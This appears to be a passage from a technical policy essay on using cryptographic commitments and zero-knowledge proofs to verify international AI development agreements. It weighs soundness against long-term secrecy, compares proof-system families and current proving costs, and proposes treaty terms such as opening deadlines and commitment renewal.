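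A developer that secretly used ten times the declared data would have undeclared data behind 90 percent of the openings, so two random checks would catch it 99 percent of the time. Claims about the content of the data are harder to verify. The developer can run a public classifier on randomly chosen documents inside the proof. A sample of about 23,000 documents is enough to show, with 99 percent confidence, that the share of forbidden material is at most one percentage point above the share in the sample. But the sample would almost certainly miss a few forbidden documents among billions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests repeating part of the training to check that a country filtered its data.

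In *zkLLMPoT*, the auditor chooses the test texts for an evaluation after the developer has committed to the weights, so the developer cannot train the model on them. Other proposals look for undeclared computation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) monitors the connection between a computing cluster and the outside world. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* gives the verifier only signed hashes of such evidence, while the prover keeps the contents in case of a later challenge. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could verify compliance with rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

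### How the proposals treat time

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), which describes a system for checking answers from commercial models, comes closest to discussing lifetimes. It limits the chance of successful cheating over the whole life of a service and aims to keep one commitment to the weights hidden through any number of proofs. But it measures that lifetime in proofs and attempted forgeries, not in years.

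*zkLLMPoT* assumes that the auditor's computing power is limited, so its secrecy guarantee does not cover an auditor who breaks the cryptography in 2045. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues likewise aim for computational zero-knowledge within one audit session. They treat binding more carefully by including the chance that the developer reopens a commitment in their bound on cheating and by setting deadlines for openings. In the system with signed hashes, the prover keeps the contents "for as long as needed", so the hashes must stay binding for that long, and an agreement would have to specify a date.

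### Four families of proof systems

IPTF, which publishes guidance on private systems built on Ethereum, compares the main families of proof systems by their assumptions and proof sizes. The table adds whether each family's zero-knowledge is statistical, which matters most to a developer with long-lived secrets.

| Family | Soundness depends on | Statistical zero-knowledge? | What a large quantum computer breaks | Usual proof size |
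|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing-based (Groth16, PLONK with KZG) | Hard problems on special elliptic curves, and a deleted setup secret | Yes with proper blinding; perfect for Groth16 | Soundness | 200 to 400 bytes |
| Discrete-logarithm (Bulletproofs, Halo 2) | The discrete logarithm problem on an elliptic curve | Yes with proper blinding | Soundness | About 1 kilobyte |
| Hash-based (STARKs) | A hash function without findable collisions | Depends on the design; some deployed systems have no zero-knowledge | Nothing outright, but it speeds up searches | 50 to 250 kilobytes; megabytes for large AI models |
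| Lattice-based | Finding short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions) | Depends on the design | Nothing known in practice | Tens of kilobytes in research systems |

All four families produce arguments, so State B always has to rely on an assumption for soundness. This is hard to avoid for large computations. In 2001 Oded Goldreich, Salil Vadhan and Avi Wigderson gave evidence that statistically sound proofs cannot in general be much shorter than the secret data they are about, so one for a petabyte log would probably be roughly a petabyte long.

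A quantum computer would break the soundness of the first two families but leave the secrets safe, so they are better for a developer than the label "not post-quantum" suggests. "Harvest now, decrypt later" is a threat to secrecy, although IPTF applies the warning to proofs whose soundness must last.

Hash-based systems can have the opposite weakness, in that their proofs can leak secrets. The prover encodes its data, builds a Merkle tree over the encoding and opens a few random positions. Unless it first masks the data with random values, every opening reveals something about the data. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) presents a hash-based system without masking and warns that about 19,000 proofs about the same model would reveal its weights. One graphics processor could produce that many in about three weeks, and anyone who held them could recover the weights without breaking any cryptographic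 assumption.

Some systems add zero-knowledge by wrapping one proof in another, as Google did when it put a Groth16 proof around SP1's hash-based proof. The Groth16 proof is tiny, but a cheating prover can now succeed by breaking either system. Masking the hash-based proof directly avoids this added risk. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes VEIL, a tool from SP1's maker, Succinct, that adds zero-knowledge to such proofs for about 3 percent more work.

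The developer should also ask how long the random strings in the Merkle tree are. If each entry gets a 128-bit string and a 256-bit hash, usually only one likely entry matches the hash, and an attacker with unlimited computing power can find it. Strings of 1,024 bits, as in the Halevi–Micali construction, prevent this and take little storage, but a designer who considers only today's attackers has no reason to make them that long.

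### How much confidence each assumption deserves

The best assumption for two months may be a poor one for ten years. Elliptic curves have withstood forty years of attacks by ordinary computers, and if they fail, it will probably be because someone has built a large enough quantum computer. State B can judge whether one is likely to exist by March 2027, but it has a much weaker basis for predicting whether one will exist by 2037.

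Pairings need more caution because they give an attacker additional structure to exploit. In 2016, a faster attack reduced the estimated security of BN254, a popular curve for pairings, from about 128 bits to about 100. An attack would still take around 2^100 steps, which nobody can carry out in two months. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) uses this curve to prove randomly chosen layers of models as large as Llama-2-70B.

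Newer cryptographic assumptions can fail suddenly, as the one behind the encryption method SIKE did. In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed how to recover SIKE keys in about an hour on one processor core. Their attack used extra information in SIKE's public keys and did not solve the more general problem behind the method. Google and Cloudflare had tested SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, but combined it with elliptic-curve encryption. An eavesdropper who recorded that traffic can now break the SIKE layer and needs only a quantum computer to break the other. If a proof checked in 2019 had relied on SIKE's assumption for its soundness, the 2022 attack would hardly have mattered.

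Lattices have a longer record than SIKE had, but efficient schemes also use lattices with extra structure. In August 2026 Marin Ivezic reviewed two new results: a preprint by Daniel Simon on the dihedral coset problem (a quantum problem with known links to lattices) and a paper by Wen and Zheng that relates one hard problem to another. In *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug*, Ivezic concludes that neither result breaks lattice commitments, but that lattices carry a real and growing risk. The theoretical attack by Claude reported on 1 December adds to that risk. The risk matters most where lattice encryption has to protect the developer's messages until 2057, and much less where a lattice-based proof only has to be sound in March 2027.

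Conservative hash functions are the best candidates for guarantees that must last ten years. SHA-256 dates from 2001, and nobody has published a collision for the full function. *SoK: Stablecoins in the Quantum Era* (Chatzigiannis et al., 2026) advises issuers of stablecoins (digital coins meant to keep a steady value) to replace vulnerable public-key methods first and to leave hash functions of adequate size alone unless they have a specific reason to change them. Quantum computers could in theory find a SHA-256 collision in about 2^85 steps, but only with an enormous quantum memory, and the developer would need the collision before t0.

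Proofs about SHA-256 are slow. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues count about 7,500 constraints, the basic units of proving work, for each block that SHA-256 processes. Poseidon, a hash function designed for proofs and published in 2019, needs about 75 per call. At the proving speed they assume for 1,024 graphics processors, hashing a petabyte log with SHA-256 inside a proof would take about four years. Poseidon would take about two weeks if each call covered as much data as a SHA-256 block. The parties could use Poseidon inside the proof, where it only has to stay secure until March 2027, and SHA-256 for the log. State B would then check at random positions that both commitments contain the same entries.

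Public research may also become a worse guide to all of these assumptions. Babbush and colleagues argue that researchers should stop publishing the details of improved quantum attacks, to avoid misuse. If others agree, State B will learn less about how close a break is, but a state with its own cryptanalysts will still know what they have found.

### What proofs about AI models cost now

In 2024 a system called Kaizen needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. Another system from that year, zkLLM, took just over 13 minutes to prove that a language model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) later measured zkLLM on a model with 7 billion parameters, where it took 388 seconds and produced a proof of 183 kilobytes.

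Newer systems handle much larger models. According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve proves the outputs of Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion parameters, while hiding its weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* also lists VeriLoRA, which proves fine-tuning steps, and the start-up Attestable. *NanoZK* (2026) uses Halo 2 for the much smaller GPT-2.

| System | What it proves | Model size (parameters) | Reported proving time | Soundness depends on |
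|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Next token after a text | 400.7 billion | 111 tokens of text per second | Hash functions |
| Sable | Every token of a reply | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Hash functions |
| Attestable | Replies | 31 billion | 53 tokens per second | Company describes it as post-quantum |
| FlashProve-Next | Random samples of a reply's computation | 0.6 billion | 450 seconds | Hash functions |
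| NanoZK | One layer of GPT-2 | GPT-2 scale | About 68 seconds (projected) | Discrete logarithms |
| zkLLMPoT | Main operations of a test on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds | A pairing-friendly elliptic curve |
| VeriLoRA | One step of fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds | Elliptic curves |

These times come from different hardware and cover different claims. FlashProve's proofs are about 19 megabytes and Sable's are usually more than 100, while NanoZK's are a few kilobytes. The size matters little to a government that archives a few thousand proofs. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that Attestable's figures are early results from one graphics processor and that the system is still limited to 16,000 tokens.

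Most of these systems prove a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, because floating-point results depend on the order of the additions. Solberg found that this version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original 86 percent of the time, so its evaluation results might differ from those of the model a company actually runs. Song proves samples of the original calculation instead, but at the default setting a provider can get almost half of the computation wrong and still pass. Lowering the share of errors allowed from 50 to 10 percent raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073.

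Full proofs of large training runs are still impractical. VeriLoRA takes about a thousand times as long as the fine-tuning step it proves. At that rate, proving every step of a 60-day run on the same hardware would take more than 160 years. Even at Sable's overhead of about 50 times for inference, the proof would take eight years, but State B expects it in two months.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues avoid this by proving only sampled steps. They estimate that their design would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of a 100-million-dollar run and that a working prototype is about 36 months away. When they wrote in June 2026, nobody had yet proved a full training step for a language model in its original arithmetic. Sampling also means State B should worry about false steps that the samples miss. If 1 percent of the steps are false, 1,000 samples miss all of them with a probability of about 1 in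 23,000, which is far larger than the chance of breaking a good hash function. A single false step would almost always escape. A developer can hardly hide much extra computation in one step, but may be able to hide a few forbidden documents.

### Four objects and their dates

The four dates depend on what a developer seals. In the example below, the log's inspection period is five years instead of ten, and the developer retires the model in 2031.

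| Object | t0 | t1 | t2 | t3 | Suitable combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off compute claim | January 2027 | March 2027 | None | 2057 | Statistically hiding commitment, a proof with statistical zero-knowledge, and a dated acceptance record |
| Training log | January 2027 | March 2027 | January 2032 | 2057 | Statistically hiding commitments that are binding under a conservative hash, renewed in 2030 |
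| Model weights | January 2027 | Every proof until 2031 | 2031 | 2032 | Hash-based commitment and zero-knowledge proofs, with a limit on their number |
| Personal training data | January 2027 | March 2027 | January 2032 | About 2110 | Separate statistically hiding commitments, no network transfers, and deletion after inspection |

For the one-off compute claim, soundness and binding only have to last until March 2027, because State B opens nothing after that. The secrets behind the claim must stay hidden until 2057. A Groth16 proof fits these requirements well, even though a quantum computer will probably be able to forge one some day. Both states should contribute to the setup secret, and the developer should check the resulting parameters, because badly formed ones could make its proofs leak secrets. If other states may join later and want to check the file themselves, a masked hash-based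 proof is worth its extra size.

**A training log open for five years.** Pedersen commitments might stop being binding before 2032, and ElGamal commitments might expose the log before 2057. The Halevi–Micali construction with SHA-256 avoids both problems. The developer can also make a second commitment with SHA-3, which has a different internal design, and would then have to break both hash functions to change an entry. For proofs after 2027, State B should accept only proof systems that it still trusts on the day of the check.

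The developer must also keep enough data to answer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that one copy of the weights of Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, so saving every step of a 100,000-step run would need 81 petabytes. Saving every hundredth step reduces this to 810 terabytes, but the developer must then recompute the steps in between. Different types of chip round and add numbers differently, so the developer would have to keep some of the original chips, or software that imitates them exactly, until 2032.

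**Model weights.** Every proof that a company is running the approved model refers to the same commitment, so binding must last as long as the model is in service. The weights must stay secret for only about five years in this example, so computational hiding is a reasonable risk. The larger danger is making too many proofs, because FlashProve's commitment may start to leak after 688,127 batches. One processor running continuously would take almost five years to reach that limit, but a hundred would take less than three weeks. The agreement should therefore cap the number of proofs for each commitment or require a design like Song's, which has no such limit.

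State B could ask for a statistically binding commitment to the weights, but that commitment could not be short. There are far more possible sets of weights than 256-bit values, so many sets must share the same value. The developer would have to give State B something about as long as the weights, in effect an encrypted copy. A strong cipher such as AES-256 could keep that copy fairly safe for five years, but few developers would want a rival to hold it. State B would also gain little, because a hash commitment is very likely to stay binding until 2031.

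**Personal training data.** Some people in the data may still be alive in 2110, and nobody can sensibly predict which computational assumptions will hold that long. The developer should commit to personal records separately, prove claims about them without opening them, and never send them over a network for verification. It should delete the records and the random strings when the inspection period ends in 2032.

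Deletion protects people fully only if the commitment is statistically hiding. If it is statistically binding instead, a later attacker could recover the erased data from it. But if someone asks the developer in 2029 to erase their data, State B may suspect that the developer is destroying evidence. The agreement could allow the erasure once the developer has proved that the record is not in a forbidden category. Deleting the record does not remove anything the model has memorised, so weights that may contain personal data need the same long protection.

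### Which side should accept the risk

State A can argue that exposure is permanent. If State B decrypts the log in 2045, no later agreement can make it secret again, and the developer may never learn that it happened. State B can answer that an undetected violation may also do permanent harm, especially if the agreement exists to prevent a dangerous AI system. If a forged proof hid a forbidden model in 2027 and that model caused a disaster in 2028, discovering the forgery afterward would not undo the harm.

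For the log and the personal data, it is still more reasonable for State B to rely on the assumption than for the developer to do so, because soundness has to last two months and secrecy at least thirty years. State B also has other evidence, such as chip counts, inspections and reruns of parts of the training, while the developer cannot make a leaked secret safe again. In return, State B should be able to choose fresh parameters for live proofs, insist on conservative hash functions and set the number of random checks.

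The parties have more room to bargain over the weights. The developer of a commercial model that will soon be obsolete can accept computational hiding for the weights, and State B can ask for more proofs about the model in return for giving up statistical binding on the log. This trade makes little sense for a military model whose weaknesses must stay secret for decades.

### Terms that an agreement could fix

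**Opening deadlines.** Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the auditor, here State B, commit to a random seed before each stretch of training and reveal it only after the developer has frozen its record. The commitment needs to hide the seed only until the freeze, but it must bind State B until the reveal, so that neither side can influence the sample. The developer must then answer by a fixed date. A late or missing answer counts as a violation, and State B never draws a replacement.

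This rule is strict because accepting excuses would make the check unreliable. Suppose 1 percent of the steps are false and State B samples 1,000 of them. If the developer may blame up to ten failures on technical problems, it will pass 58 percent of the time.

An honest developer can also fail some checks, because chips occasionally make calculation errors that nobody notices. The rates that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report imply about 3 to 26 such errors in a run of 10^24 FLOP. If 26 steps out of 100,000 contain an error, an honest developer has up to a 23 percent chance of having at least one of them in the sample. The agreement could therefore allow up to two failures, whatever their cause. The honest developer would then fail verification about 0.2 percent of the time, and the cheat in the example would pass about 0.3 percent of the time.

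The developer should renew its commitment to the log on a fixed date, such as January 2030, even if nobody has found a weakness. Otherwise the two sides may still be arguing about whether a new attack is serious when the binding fails. Either side should also be able to demand an extra renewal at any time, since a false alarm does little harm.

The agreement should list permitted assumptions separately for each guarantee. A single list of "approved cryptography" could exclude a Groth16 proof that is adequate for a one-off claim, yet include lattice encryption for messages that must stay secret until 2057. A better list might allow any proof system that both sides trust on the day of the check, but require two different hash functions for binding and statistical hiding for secrets that must be kept for more than ten years. The list should also cover the channel for openings.

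If someone breaks the proof system, State B keeps its old acceptance records and stops accepting new proofs in that format. If a commitment to the log stops being binding before the developer has renewed it, State B should keep the entries it has already checked and give little weight to any new opening. It would then need another right to replace those openings, such as extra inspections or access to an escrowed copy. State B should also be somewhat suspicious of a renewal made shortly before the break became public, because the developer might have known about the attack first.

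The agreement can do much less about a break in secrecy. State B could promise to delete old ciphertexts, but State A cannot check that no copy remains. The useful terms limit in advance what State B receives, for example by having it read sensitive entries in a guarded room and by opening only the entries a particular question requires.
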